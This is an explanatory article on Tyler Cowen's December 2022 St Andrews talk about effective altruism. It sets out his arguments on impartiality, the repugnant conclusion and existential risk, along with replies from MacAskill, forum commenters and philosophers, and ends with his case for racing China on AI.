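# Tyler Cowen's 2022 talk on effective altruism and existential risk

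## The talk, its occasion and what Cowen accepted

On 15 December 2022 the American economist Tyler Cowen gave an online talk about effective altruism for the University of St Andrews. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers. Cowen, a friendly outsider, judged EA strongly positive on balance but spent most of the roughly 35-minute talk on his disagreements with it. He doubted how far impartial calculation can go and thought the movement put too much weight on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He also disagreed with effective altruists about artificial intelligence and about their own politics.

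Cowen teaches economics at George Mason University in Virginia and directs its Mercatus Center. Many people know him from Marginal Revolution, the blog he has run with his colleague Alex Tabarrok since 2003, according to Econ Focus (2022), the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Since 2018 he has also led Emergent Ventures, a grant programme for people with unusual talent, some of them still in high school, and he screens most of the applications himself. The programme had funded more than 1,000 people by June 2025, when George Mason University (2025) announced that Time magazine had put Cowen on its first list of influential philanthropists.

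EA grew out of work on global poverty. 80,000 Hours, an EA nonprofit that gives career advice, describes the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord as perhaps the movement's prime mover between 2007 and 2013. Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members have pledged more than $3 billion to the most effective charities they can find. The standard example is giving bed nets to protect children from malaria. Ord later wrote *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, and the movement's interests also widened to include such risks. The EA Talks podcast page for *Closing session & Fireside Chat* lists pandemic prevention, AI safety and nuclear security alongside global health and animal welfare. Much of the newer work rests on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people could live in it. Mounk introduces William MacAskill as a cofounder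 of the movement in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*. MacAskill defended longtermism in *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022.

### The event and its record

The university's Centre for Ethics, Philosophy and Public Affairs (CEPPA) held the event on Microsoft Teams from 4:00 to 5:30 pm. The hosts were Luca Stroppa and Theron Pummer, a St Andrews philosopher who had discussed the demands of altruism on Philosophy Talk's *Effective Altruism* (2022) that summer. CEPPA advertised the talk as "The Philosophy of Effective Altruism", and the abstract had four questions: what EA's strengths and weaknesses are, as moral philosophy and as a practical guide; whether it is best thought of as an optimising approach; how important existential risk is, especially next to maximising economic growth; and how the new form of EA differs from standard utilitarianism. Cowen discussed the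 first and last at length. He hardly mentioned economic growth in his prepared remarks, though it is the main subject of his writing about the long run.

Video and audio of the event exist, along with a transcript of Cowen's remarks. Peter Hartree posted the transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum, according to Pablo and Leo's topic page there, *Tyler Cowen*. OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper generated the text, and Hartree made a few corrections. It was online by 14 January 2023, the date of a New Savanna blog post that quotes it, *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023). The transcript covers only the prepared remarks, so it leaves out any objections the audience raised. Hartree did not transcribe the audience questions, which begin 36 minutes and 40 seconds into the recording and run for roughly an hour, or somewhat less if the event kept to its slot.

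People had been pushing back on it for months, though. On 7 July 2022 Cowen interviewed MacAskill on his podcast, in Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation (Ep. 156)*, and tried out several of the arguments he would use at St Andrews. That autumn he took questions from the journalist Kelsey Piper at EA Global, the movement's conference, in Washington. Marginal Revolution's *My EA fireside chat with Kelsey Piper, on Effective Altruism* (2023) notes that this conversation came before the "implosion" of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX and one of EA's largest donors. FTX collapsed in November. On 14 December Cowen recorded a year-end episode of Conversations with Tyler (2022) that looked back on his interview with Bankman-Fried, and he gave the St Andrews talk the next day. The prepared remarks for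 the talk do not mention FTX.

### Two reasons for approval

Cowen's first reason for liking EA was that he thought it attracted considerably more talent, as a youth movement, than anything else he knew of. He had seen this at Emergent Ventures, where the smartest and most successful applicants repeatedly turned out to have connections to EA. He considered this the most important thing about the movement, whether or not one agrees with its doctrines.

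This impression comes from one programme, and probably not from a neutral sample, because Cowen picks the winners and his audience overlaps with the movement's. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, for example, told Cowen in 2018 that reading Marginal Revolution had prompted him to study economics. Still, MacAskill accepted the observation when Cowen raised it in July. He suggested that EA had found a supply of altruistic people whom nobody else was recruiting. He also suggested that altruism is something like a luxury good, which comes more easily to people with secure prospects, and that EA's questions are interesting in themselves and bear on what a person should do. Cowen had already ruled out the explanation that EA draws clever people because it is correct, arguing that correct movements do not generally attract the cleverest people. By that reasoning, EA's ability to attract talent is not evidence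 for its claims, and Cowen did not present it as such.

The second reason was that ordinary charity is, in Cowen's words, "such a train wreck", badly conceived and badly run. He argued that anyone who demands better from it does some good, even if the particular recommendations are wrong. He gave no examples or figures. MacAskill had given an example in July, the charity ScotsCare, which dates from the early seventeenth century, when Scots in London were poor immigrants. It still serves Scots in London, although the city is now richer than much of Scotland.

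Cowen's view of conventional giving is more mixed than the talk suggests. On Conversations with Tyler he defended large gifts to top universities, for the innovation they produce, and gifts to opera, which he suspected had a very high return that he could never measure. MacAskill wanted at least an upper bound on the benefit, and guessed that even a generous one would compare poorly with the alternatives. Emergent Ventures reflects Cowen's view. In 2018 he described it as a fund for projects that were too weird, too small or too foreign for the major foundations, or whose results were too hard to measure. So Cowen and the effective altruists agree that philanthropy needs rethinking, but disagree a good deal about what it should fund.

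### The comparison with utilitarianism

Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is whichever produces the most wellbeing, counting everyone's equally. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill gave it its classical form. Cowen warned that effective altruism has no single correct definition (he had recently learned of a subgroup for Quakers). But he identified three themes that distinguish it from nineteenth-century utilitarianism and two that it inherited.

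Existential risk came first among the differences. Cowen could not recall Bentham or Mill dwelling on the end of the human world, though he allowed that they might have discussed it somewhere. Their writings certainly did show concern for posterity. MacAskill had mentioned in July that Mill wanted to keep coal in the ground for future generations because he expected it to run out. Victorians could also contemplate extinction. Issue *#6* of Future Matters, van der Merwe and Stafforini's longtermist newsletter, reprints a passage in which Charles Darwin finds it "an intolerable thought" that a cooling sun will annihilate all sentient beings. But Bentham and Mill had no programme for doing something about extinction, and Cowen's claim holds up because it was only about emphasis.

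Cowen called the next difference legibility, meaning that a person should be able to state the grounds for a moral decision, and others should be able to check and reproduce them. An effective altruist ought to be able to show why bed nets are a better use of money than a large gift to Cornell University. Cowen was unsure whether the philosophy requires this or whether the movement's members simply care about it. A utilitarian acting alone could maximise the good on a hunch, but effective altruists ask strangers to redirect their donations, which may be enough to explain why they care about legibility.

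Scalability, his third theme, is the idea that an act matters most through its effects on a vastly larger future. If humanity avoids catastrophe and keeps growing, then in ten thousand years it might have settled the galaxy and number in the trillions. An act that makes such a future even slightly more likely could outweigh any good it does today. Cowen found some of this idea in the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick and a great deal in Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher of population and future generations who died in 2017. Scalability is in tension with legibility, because researchers can count deaths in a trial of bed nets but can't run a similar trial to measure an act's effect on a galactic future.

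Cowen thought EA had inherited, among other things, a faith in the power of philosophy. He took MacAskill and the philosopher Nick Bostrom to believe that philosophy can ultimately govern all of a person's decisions. Cowen saw it as one useful tool among several, including prudence, management, economics, history and asking one's friends, and thought wisdom lay in weighing them all. This is a little unfair to MacAskill, who told him in July that he was not a utilitarian, that he gave some credence to a range of moral theories and sought a compromise between them, and that in practice he relied heavily on common sense. But seeking a compromise between moral theories is still a philosophical method, and MacAskill did say that moral reasoning should be more ambitious than Cowen thought it should be.

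The other inheritance was impartiality, which means giving equal weight to everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they live. Cowen is firmly committed to impartiality across time. He and Parfit co-wrote a paper against discounting the welfare of future people, and his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments* starts from the same premise. At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, a benefit five hundred years away shrinks to about two quadrillionths of its size. As Cowen put it in Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, a nickel today can then outweigh the existence of the whole world centuries from now, which he thinks is absurd. He concludes that society should maximise the rate of sustainable economic growth, because growth compounds and wealth supports nearly everything else people value. The word "sustainable" matters because the book also gives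 high priority to keeping civilisation stable and dealing with environmental problems.

In July, MacAskill objected that growth cannot matter most in the very long run because it has to stop. Two percent a year for ten thousand years would multiply output by around 10<sup>86</sup>, but by MacAskill's figure there are only about 10<sup>67</sup> atoms within ten thousand light years. He argued that whether humanity survives, and with what values, has longer-lasting effects. Cowen answered that growth today also builds the institutions that can fight off a threat to humanity, and MacAskill agreed that, at some margin, this was the right thing to work on.

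### More impartiality, without the principle

Cowen organises most of the talk around the phrase "at the margin", which economists use for a small change from how things are now. A voter can want lower taxes at the margin without thinking that the ideal tax rate is zero. Similarly, Cowen holds that practically everyone, and every government, is far too partial, and that a push towards impartiality from here is always right. But he denies that this makes impartiality a principle that holds at every scale.

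His example of the part he accepts is Peter Singer's drowning child. Singer, a philosopher whose arguments did much to inspire EA, published it in 1972. He argued that someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. People who can save a distant child with a similarly small sacrifice therefore ought to do that too, since distance makes no moral difference. Singer had gone through the argument with Cowen in a 2009 video interview, preserved in the *Peter Singer and Tyler Cowen transcript*. At St Andrews, Cowen fully accepted what he called the "EA algorithm" for choices like this one, where it is no excuse that the child is someone else's.

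He took the same line on other subjects. He thinks people do far too little for animal welfare, but he does not believe in a single calculation that weighs all human wellbeing against that of all other creatures. He also thinks it is good to want more legible reasons, though many important moral decisions will never have them. Hartree, who posted the transcript, summarises the underlying view in *Tyler on effective altruism (December 2022)* as the idea that values make sense within "a local bubble of meaning".

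In July Cowen had put it differently, telling MacAskill that utilitarianism is a "mid-scale theory". He said it works for rent control and tariffs but fails for smaller questions, such as how to live one's own life, and for larger ones, such as the fate of all nature. MacAskill had compared moral philosophy to a "train to crazy town" that leaves common sense for increasingly strange conclusions, and admitted that he gets off before the stop where infinite amounts of value take over every decision. Cowen advised him to get off at stop 2 instead of stop 17.

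MacAskill could not see where stop 2 was. Everyone agrees that saving ten lives is better than saving one, and nothing seems to change in kind as the number rises to a thousand, a million or a billion, so it is unclear at what scale this sort of reasoning would break down. Cowen replied that the paradoxes all appear once the numbers get large enough, and that this is no accident. That may be right, but he did not locate the boundary in his reply or elsewhere in the talk.

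The gap matters most when a small step has enormous stakes. A donor who moves a thousand dollars from a museum to research on preventing human extinction has made a marginal change in the economist's sense. But the longtermist argument for that change depends on trillions of possible lives, and Cowen doubts that anyone can calculate at that scale. He used two imaginary cases to argue that the calculation fails and is not merely difficult. One is an invasion by aliens who might be happier with the Earth than humans are. The other is Parfit's repugnant conclusion, in which enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones.

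## Thought experiments about impartiality and very large numbers

Cowen never set this argument out formally, but it goes roughly as follows:

1. Some comparisons are so large or so strange that nobody can make them impartially.
2. People who face such a comparison side with their own kind.
3. No further standard exists that could correct them.
4. So impartial calculation has a limited range, even though people should be more impartial in nearly all the decisions they actually face.

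The idea that people cannot help siding with their own comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who, as Cowen reads him, saw this as a fixed feature of human psychology. Cowen further argued that if people cannot in fact escape partiality, no moral theory can fully escape it either. Most of the objections are to that inference.

### The alien invasion

Cowen describes a thought experiment that he credits to the philosopher Bernard Williams. Aliens invade the Earth, meaning to kill or enslave everyone and use the planet's resources for their own ends. Cowen asks whether a person would fight for the humans or first calculate whether the aliens would get more happiness out of the Earth. He thinks virtually everyone would fight for the humans, even if they somehow knew that the aliens would be happier. Since he accepts that the impartial comparison has an answer here,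 the case can show at most that people would ignore that answer.

Cowen told his St Andrews audience that he had put this to MacAskill and got no good answer. MacAskill did answer, though, according to the transcript published by Conversations with Tyler. He had just called it a toss-up whether a civilisation descended from humans would be better than an alien one. Cowen offered to bet 1,000 to 1 that MacAskill would fight for the humans anyway, and asked whether there was really a 50 percent chance of his joining the aliens. MacAskill replied that he gave weight to two moral views, one neutral between the species and one favouring humans, which together favour humans to some extent. But he said he would not favour humans by 10,000 to 1, and would not take a desperate measure that had an even chance of saving humanity and an even chance of wiping out both species.

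Cowen then changed the subject without saying what was wrong with MacAskill's answer. In it, MacAskill concedes to Cowen that partiality might be correct, but he limits how much it can justify. He didn't say which side he would actually join, which was what Cowen had offered to bet on.

Peter Singer was blunter in a later interview with Cowen. When Cowen said he knew of no utilitarian who would fight for the aliens, Singer replied that Cowen had just met one. Singer's aliens were much nicer than Cowen's, since they were wiser than humans, gave full weight to human interests and knew how to make the world better for everyone. Still, his answer counts against the claim that nobody can avoid siding with their own species.

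Another objection came from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum transcript, who pointed out that Cowen derives an "ought" from a psychological fact, a move that Hume himself questioned. The commenter thought responsibility better explained the choice to side with the humans. People favour their families because those relationships make them accountable, and governments favour the citizens who fund and elect them. In the invasion, each person is responsible for not letting herself be enslaved, and slavery is wrong whoever the victims are. To separate the two explanations, the commenter imagined some humans and some aliens choosing to fight each other, with no enslavement of the losers. In that case, the commenter would back whichever side's victory led to more happiness. Most people would probably still cheer for the humans, but it is much less obvious that they would be right to.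 This suggests that the case for siding with the humans in Cowen's version depends heavily on the enslavement.

Another reader defended Cowen, replying that a utilitarian cannot simply appeal to the wrongness of slavery, and that Cowen would say people neither would nor should bother with such fine reasoning during an invasion. But the reader thought this turned the case into a practical question about having no time to deliberate. If humans instead landed on another planet and could enslave or exterminate its inhabitants, the reader argued, they should obviously stop and think first.

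This reversal is probably the best objection in the thread. Cowen, who believes that people are far too partial, would presumably agree that the human invaders should stop and think. But then their partiality is subject to some standard, and he needs to explain why that standard does not apply to the humans defending the Earth. The natural explanation is that the defenders are acting in self-defense, which is close to what the first commenter said.

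### The repugnant conclusion

Parfit's puzzle arises for anyone who thinks more total welfare is better. Cowen's version compares a world of 200 billion people whose lives are as rich as Goethe's or Beethoven's with a world of many trillions of beings who live on what Parfit called "muzak and potatoes". Each being in the second world is born, hears a little background music, enjoys a spoonful of potatoes and dies.

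If that life is even slightly better than no life, a large enough number of such lives has more total welfare than the excellent lives. As an invented example, suppose each excellent life has a welfare of 100 and each muzak-and-potatoes life has 0.01. The 200 billion excellent lives then total 20 trillion. Two quadrillion muzak-and-potatoes lives would match that total, and any more would exceed it.

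Cowen said at St Andrews that nobody had really solved this puzzle. His own response was that the muzak-and-potatoes beings do not live recognisably human lives, so the puzzle compares two different species. He does not think any well-defined unit of utility covers both. If so, the two totals measure different things, and the question of which is larger has no answer. People are left with their preference for the human-like beings, which Cowen admitted some would call a non-answer.

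Cowie gives this some support in *Does the repugnant conclusion have any probative force?*, arguing that nobody has a clear enough sense of what a minimally good life is like. But Cowie infers that no interesting conclusions follow from the puzzle, so presumably Cowen's conclusion about the limits of impartiality doesn't follow from it either.

Cowen had once rejected much the same response himself. In *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?* (1996), a paper in the journal *Ethics*, he proved that no method of ranking societies can meet all four of these conditions:

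- Universal domain: the method ranks every possible outcome.
- The value of total utility: more total wellbeing makes a society better in at least one respect.
- Value pluralism: no single value, in whatever quantity, can make up for massive shortfalls in all the others, such as culture and dignity.
- Nonvanishing value: a very large addition of any one value never becomes almost worthless.

To see why, take a society with little culture or dignity and keep adding people whose lives are barely worth living. Its total wellbeing rises, so its score rises. Value pluralism requires the score to stay below that of some rival society rich in culture and dignity. But a score that always rises and never passes a ceiling has to level off, and then adding more people barely raises it, which breaks the last condition.

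Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rival scores 100 and the crowded society starts at 10. If every extra trillion people adds at least one point, the crowded society passes 100 by the ninety-first extra trillion. It stays below 100 forever only if the additions shrink toward zero. For example, if the first extra trillion adds 45 points and each later trillion adds half as much as the one before, the eleventh adds about 0.04 points.

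Treating the two populations as different species means giving up universal domain. In 1996 Cowen called this "a surrender, not a solution". He argued that if the two societies were incomparable, nobody would have found the conclusion repugnant. That is a good argument, and he did not answer it at St Andrews.

The other solutions also have drawbacks. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng gives up value pluralism and accepts the repugnant conclusion. Capping how much total wellbeing can contribute to value means giving up nonvanishing value, which Cowen considered the weakest of the four conditions. But with a cap, discovering enough people on other planets could make everyone on Earth nearly worthless.

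Cowen also showed that the problem arises even without strange beings. In his Paradox of the Chairs, a very large population of happy people receives a windfall. They can use it either to give twenty million of them fantastically happy lives or to make everyone's chair very slightly more comfortable. If the population is large enough, improving the chairs adds more total happiness. If choosing the chairs seems absurd, the reason cannot be a difference between species, because everyone involved is an ordinary person.

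Parfit fixes the quality of the poor lives first and then makes the population as large as he needs. In *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion*, Cowen (2001) thought this made the puzzle similar to Pascal's wager. He proposed instead setting a maximum population in advance and then judging the poor lives to be worth very little. If the maximum is 10 quadrillion, for instance, lives worth less than 0.002 each can never add up to the 20 trillion in the example above.

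To justify such a low value, he argued that imagining many copies of a thing helps people judge what one is worth. A child would still be special if its parents had many more, while a mediocre hot dog would not. He had no conclusive argument for this intuition. His reasoning is also nearly circular, because the low value comes partly from the judgment that the conclusion is repugnant. The proposal also puts both kinds of life on a single scale, which Cowen said in 2022 could not be done.

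MacAskill's July challenge was to name the scale at which the arithmetic stops working. The response about species gives a partial answer, that it stops working when the kind of life changes, whatever the numbers are. But kinds of life can differ by degrees. If the welfare of the 200 billion is lowered from 100 to 99, then to 98, with people added each time, no single step seems to produce a new species. Cowen could plausibly say that comparisons become gradually less meaningful along the way, but that doesn't tell anyone when to stop adding people.

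MacAskill also argued, on Conversations with Tyler, that this is a problem for everyone, because every moral theory has to say when it is good to bring a new flourishing life into existence, and every answer has very unintuitive implications. He thought the repugnant conclusion was the least bad of them. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, also point to formal proofs that nobody can avoid it without giving something else up. So MacAskill thought Cowen would have to abandon moral consistency, not just utilitarianism. Cowen then asked whether EA should be anti-abortion, which is also a question about population ethics.

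Cowen's own 1996 paper supports MacAskill here. In it, Cowen wrote that people should not treat counterexamples as knockdown arguments, because every ranking that meets certain basic requirements is vulnerable to some. He thought it more useful to ask which theory has the least unappetising implications. On that approach, the repugnant conclusion counts against total utilitarianism but cannot show by itself that Cowen's alternative is better.

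### Double or nothing

The other case Cowen pressed on MacAskill involves risk. A demon offers a 51 percent chance of doubling the whole world, future included, but otherwise everything disappears. Cowen said he had put this to Sam Bankman-Fried, who said yes.

The expected value is 0.51 × 2, or 1.02 worlds, so anyone who simply maximises expected value takes the bet every time it is offered. After ten rounds the expected value has risen to about 1.22 worlds, but the chance that anything still exists is 0.51<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.12 percent. All of the expected value comes from the roughly 1 in 840 chance of ending up with 1,024 worlds.

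MacAskill would not play either, saying he would not stake one perfectly blissful galaxy on an even chance of having all 20 billion reachable galaxies flourish. He admitted that this was hard to defend in theory, since it seems to require that the future already has close to the most value possible. Because he gives weight to several moral views, he would want much better odds. Cowen offered him 90 to 10, repeated 200 times, which leaves about a 1 in 1.4 billion chance of survival.

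Cowen saw refusal of the bet as more evidence that moral reasoning is embedded in people's partiality towards themselves. This evidence is weak, because a perfectly impartial person would also refuse if they disliked risk or thought each extra world mattered less than the last. MacAskill attributed the problem to how expected value theory trades probability against value. His diagnosis seems better for this case, though, as Cowen pointed out, the repugnant conclusion involves no probabilities.

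One commenter on the talk blamed hubris for what happened at FTX and thought the formal answer to the puzzle mattered little. A philosopher can accept the bet because the puzzle removes every practical doubt. In real life, it would take hubris to trust the odds and the honesty of whoever offered them, and someone running a financial company also has to reckon with margin calls, regulation and their own inability to forecast.

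### Whether anyone can get off the train

All these cases are stops on MacAskill's train to crazy town. In *Getting on a different train* (2022), an essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum a couple of months before the talk, Peter McLaughlin traces the metaphor to the researcher Ajeya Cotra and asks whether passengers can get off at all. Hartree summarised Cowen's reservations under the heading "unbounded commensurability isn't a thing", meaning that values cannot be traded off against each other without limit, and pointed readers to both McLaughlin's essay and the 1996 paper.

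McLaughlin applies Cowen's theorem to EA as a whole. Effective altruists want scale always to matter (nonvanishing value), which is why they give so much weight to the vast future. They also want rights, family ties and common sense to outweigh it sometimes (value pluralism). No theory that ranks every option can satisfy both conditions. The train of effective altruist reasoning therefore "might be an express service", with no place to stop before its most extreme conclusions.

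McLaughlin did not think MacAskill's compromise between moral views helped, because combining them also requires a way to rank options. Suppose MacAskill gave the view that is neutral between humans and aliens only a tenth of the weight. If both views measure value on a common scale, the neutral one still determines the ranking once there are enough aliens. Commenters objected that this is true of only some methods of combining views. Variance voting, for example, rescales each theory so that none dominates just because its numbers are bigger. McLaughlin doubted that this could work for an unlimited range of options.

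McLaughlin was a little over 60 percent confident in his own solution, which is to give up universal domain and treat utilitarianism as a model that works in some contexts. He defends this by adapting a point from Bernard Williams, that insisting on a line can be principled even though there may be no principled place to draw it. This is also the best available defence of Cowen's failure to say where stop 2 is. But McLaughlin criticises Cowen for defining the limit by scale, because effective altruists are right to care about scale when they compare charities. He thinks they still need an account of when their kind of reasoning works.

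In *The train to crazy town*, Chappell (2026) looks for a practical limit rather than a theoretical one, and proposes dividing resources among several credible moral outlooks and keeping to commonsense constraints, because human calculation is fallible. A donor who did this could give longtermism a fixed share of the budget that would not grow with the number of future people. Someone would still have to choose the shares, and it is hard to see what formula they could use.

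### Animals and legible reasons

Cowen's doubts about weighing human wellbeing against that of animals follow from the same argument. He said that humans already use about half of habitable land for agriculture, and that solar power will probably take up more. In any world with billions of people, humans do something close to exterminating many other species. Cowen has no theory of how far this is justified. He is sure only that people will do it anyway, and that they won't give the land to cockroaches on the grounds that a house can hold more cockroaches than people.

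MacAskill is also reluctant to calculate here, but for a different reason. On Conversations with Tyler he said he did not know whether the lives of wild animals were good or bad overall. The answer depends on whether wellbeing consists of conscious experience or of getting what one wants, and on whether creatures such as ants are conscious. He would not pave over the jungle given this uncertainty. But he thought that concern for wild animals was not far from concern for pets, and he wanted more research. Research might eventually remove the obstacle if it is ignorance, as MacAskill believes, but not if it is the lack of a common unit, as Cowen believes.

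If there is no way to compare human and animal welfare, it is unclear how Cowen knows that people do too little for animals. Perhaps he needs only rough comparisons. A person can tell that an elephant is heavier than a mouse without weighing them, and can judge that sparing a hen years of misery matters more than saving a few pennies on eggs. That would explain why Cowen is confident about small changes but has no view on how to divide up the planet. But it would also mean that some impartial comparisons between species are possible, and that they fail when the two sides are closely matched, regardless of how large the numbers are.

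The argument also explains Cowen's doubts about legibility. If an important choice rests partly on loyalty to one's own kind, nobody can give reasons for it that an outsider would have to accept. He had complained to MacAskill about effective altruists who argue over how many chickens are worth a cow. But the same reasoning could protect prejudice, since someone who favours their own country or race can also say that the choice reflects a partiality no calculation could correct. Cowen insists that people are already far too partial, which gives him grounds to object, but only if he can still compare the interests on each side.

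## Estimates and forecasts about nuclear war, the far future and AI

Someone can reject all of Cowen's arguments about aliens and muzak and still doubt that existential risk belongs at the centre of EA. Even if trillions of future lives would outweigh everything happening today, the case for prioritising existential risk also depends on how likely those lives are and whether a donor can make them likelier. Cowen was pessimistic about both.

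### Nuclear war as the larger risk

Cowen thinks war, and nuclear war in particular, is a larger risk than AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks). At St Andrews he said he was "at least 50x" more worried about nuclear war than some effective altruists he knew who worried more about AGI. The figure compares his level of worry with theirs, so it does not mean that he considers nuclear war fifty times likelier than an AI catastrophe. He did not explain how he arrived at the figure or give a probability for either event, so it is probably best read as "much more".

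The two dangers Cowen had in mind were escalation in Ukraine, where Vladimir Putin had talked of using nuclear weapons, and a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan. He wanted more people to work on both, but he didn't think that EA or he himself had anything in particular to add to those debates. If existential risk mostly means war between great powers, then EA's advice amounts to thinking harder about foreign policy, which the American foreign policy establishment was already doing in 1953. Existential risk would then no longer be what he called the "central room" in the EA house.

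He had made a similar argument earlier that year on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Tyler Cowen - Talent, Collapse, & Pessimism of Sex* (2022), where he complained that effective altruists tend to know too little about history and other cultures. He also said that existential risk matters much more than almost anyone thinks, and that he favoured a programme to protect the Earth from asteroids. So he objects less to the goal than to the idea that EA has special methods for reaching it.

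This argument is incomplete, because effective altruists try to choose causes by how much good an extra person or dollar would do, which depends on more than the size of the risk. If nobody knows what to do about Taiwan, a donor could reasonably choose a smaller risk where more can be done. Cowen therefore also needs to show that work on AI risk is futile, and he tries to do so with most of his claims about AI.

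### Small risks over a thousand years

Cowen thinks the chance of a major nuclear war in any single year is tiny, probably smaller than most people believe. But the risk accumulates over the years, and he calculated that such a war, or one fought with later weapons, is quite likely within a thousand years.

If the risk is a constant p each year, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The result depends enormously on p:

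| Yearly risk | 1,000 years | 30,000 years | 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | about 10<sup>−13</sup> | below 10<sup>−43</sup> |
| 0.01% | 90% | 5% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 74% | 37% |

Cowen used 30,000 years as his example of when people might colonise the galaxy. He said that counting on such a future looked to him like Pascal's wager, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dominates a decision. That comparison is fair if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent. But if it is 0.01 percent, the chance of surviving that long is about 5 percent, which is not tiny, since people routinely insure against less likely things.

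Cowen never gave a value for p. A yearly risk of about 0.07 percent gives an even chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. In an earlier talk at Stanford he had guessed, half joking, that humanity had 700 or 800 years left, which implies a yearly risk of about 0.13 percent if that is an average. Either figure is high enough to support the comparison with Pascal's wager, but only if Cowen is sure of it. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that the yearly risk is 0.1 percent but gives a 10 percent chance to its being 0.001 percent. Their estimate of humanity's chance of lasting 30,000 years is about 7 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the risk is 0.001 percent. Cowen can treat the far future as negligible only if he rules out such low risks almost completely, and nobody knows enough to do that.

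The calculation also treats a nuclear war as the end, though Cowen accepts that it would probably not kill everyone. He expects it to destroy civilisation and set humanity back many millennia, leaving the survivors unable to deflect an asteroid. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he described a very small population with medieval living standards under feudal rule. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that humanity had already emerged from feudalism once. Cowen replied that people had lived for hundreds of thousands of years with almost no progress, for reasons nobody understands, and that few of the many fairly independent societies around 1500 were advancing much. He said there was no reason to assume recovery, though he would not call it impossible.

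A collapse is an existential catastrophe only if the loss is permanent. If humanity recovers from nine collapses in ten, a 0.1 percent yearly risk of war becomes a 0.01 percent yearly risk of permanent ruin. Ignoring recovery time, the chance that humanity still has a future after 30,000 years rises from about 10<sup>−13</sup> to 5 percent. Cowen's pessimism about the galaxy therefore depends as much on his doubts about recovery as on the chance of war, and he admits that there are no good theories of recovery.

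### What one safer century is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad gives a more careful version of Cowen's argument. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts from a simple model, due to Toby Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is v(1 − r) for this century, plus v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> for the next, and so on, which adds up to

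V = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20 percent, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the risk after that, raises the chance of reaching the end of the century by r. Reaching the end is worth v/r, counting the century itself and everything that might follow, so the gain is r × v/r, or v. This is the value of exactly one century, however dangerous the world is. In a more dangerous world there is more risk to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel out.

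Thorstad tries several ways of rescuing the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Assuming that the value of each century grows over time helps, but mostly if the risk is low. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 times the value of the present century when the risk per century is 0.2 percent, but only 4.5 times when it is 20 percent. If every century has the same value, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth in all centuries is worth five-ninths of a century. These results are awkward for people who argue both that existential risk is extremely high and that reducing it matters more than anything else.

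Their best reply is the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Thorstad traces the phrase to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations acquiring the power to destroy themselves before learning to control it. A young civilisation might be like an infant who can expect to live for decades after surviving a dangerous first year.

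Suppose, as an invented example, that the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.1 percent afterwards. Removing this century's risk is then worth about 160 centuries instead of one. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, removing this century's risk is worth fewer than four, because humanity will probably die out later anyway. The longtermist argument therefore depends on the danger passing fairly soon, and Thorstad thinks the evidence for that is weak.

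Only a few countries can afford nuclear weapons today, but Cowen, by contrast, expects technological progress to make them, or something equally destructive, much cheaper. More angry or crazy people would then be able to destroy a large part of the world. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to acquire weapons of mass killing in the 1980s and 1990s, shows that such people exist. Some longtermists hope that settling other planets would end the danger, but Cowen had told Patel in an earlier interview that this was another kind of Pascal's wager, in which only space matters.

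Cowen's premise is plausible, but he gave no evidence about how fast defences might improve. It is also in tension with his preference for economic growth, since growth pays for the technology that makes weapons cheap. The case for reducing existential risk does not depend on humanity settling the galaxy. Lowering the chance that everyone dies this century by 0.1 percentage points would save about eight million people in expectation, counting only those alive today. That would be an excellent result for a charity, even if it is not astronomically better than everything else.

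### The race with China

All of these calculations treat the risk as roughly steady for centuries. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Cowen had overlooked the possibility that AGI would arrive soon, in which case most of the danger might fall within a few years. That view has become more common since. Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many people in AI safety expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and to produce superintelligence, far beyond the most capable humans, soon after.

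At St Andrews, Cowen mainly argued that nobody can stop AI development. He could see the case for halting it if that were possible, but he considered the United Nations powerless and noted that several countries are developing the technology. He thought the real question was whether the United States or China would come first. He wanted the United States to win, both out of partiality and for broadly utilitarian reasons, and so favoured going "full steam ahead".

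He repeated the argument in an essay on Marginal Revolution in March 2023, which The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He wrote that waiting would only produce a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. In a line-by-line reply, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the race argument doesn't affect how dangerous AI is. Using numbers he did not endorse, he imagined a 50 percent chance of everyone dying if America builds AGI quickly and a 75 percent chance if China does. He argued that America should then build it first if someone must, but that the situation would still be a disaster and a strong reason to look for a way out.

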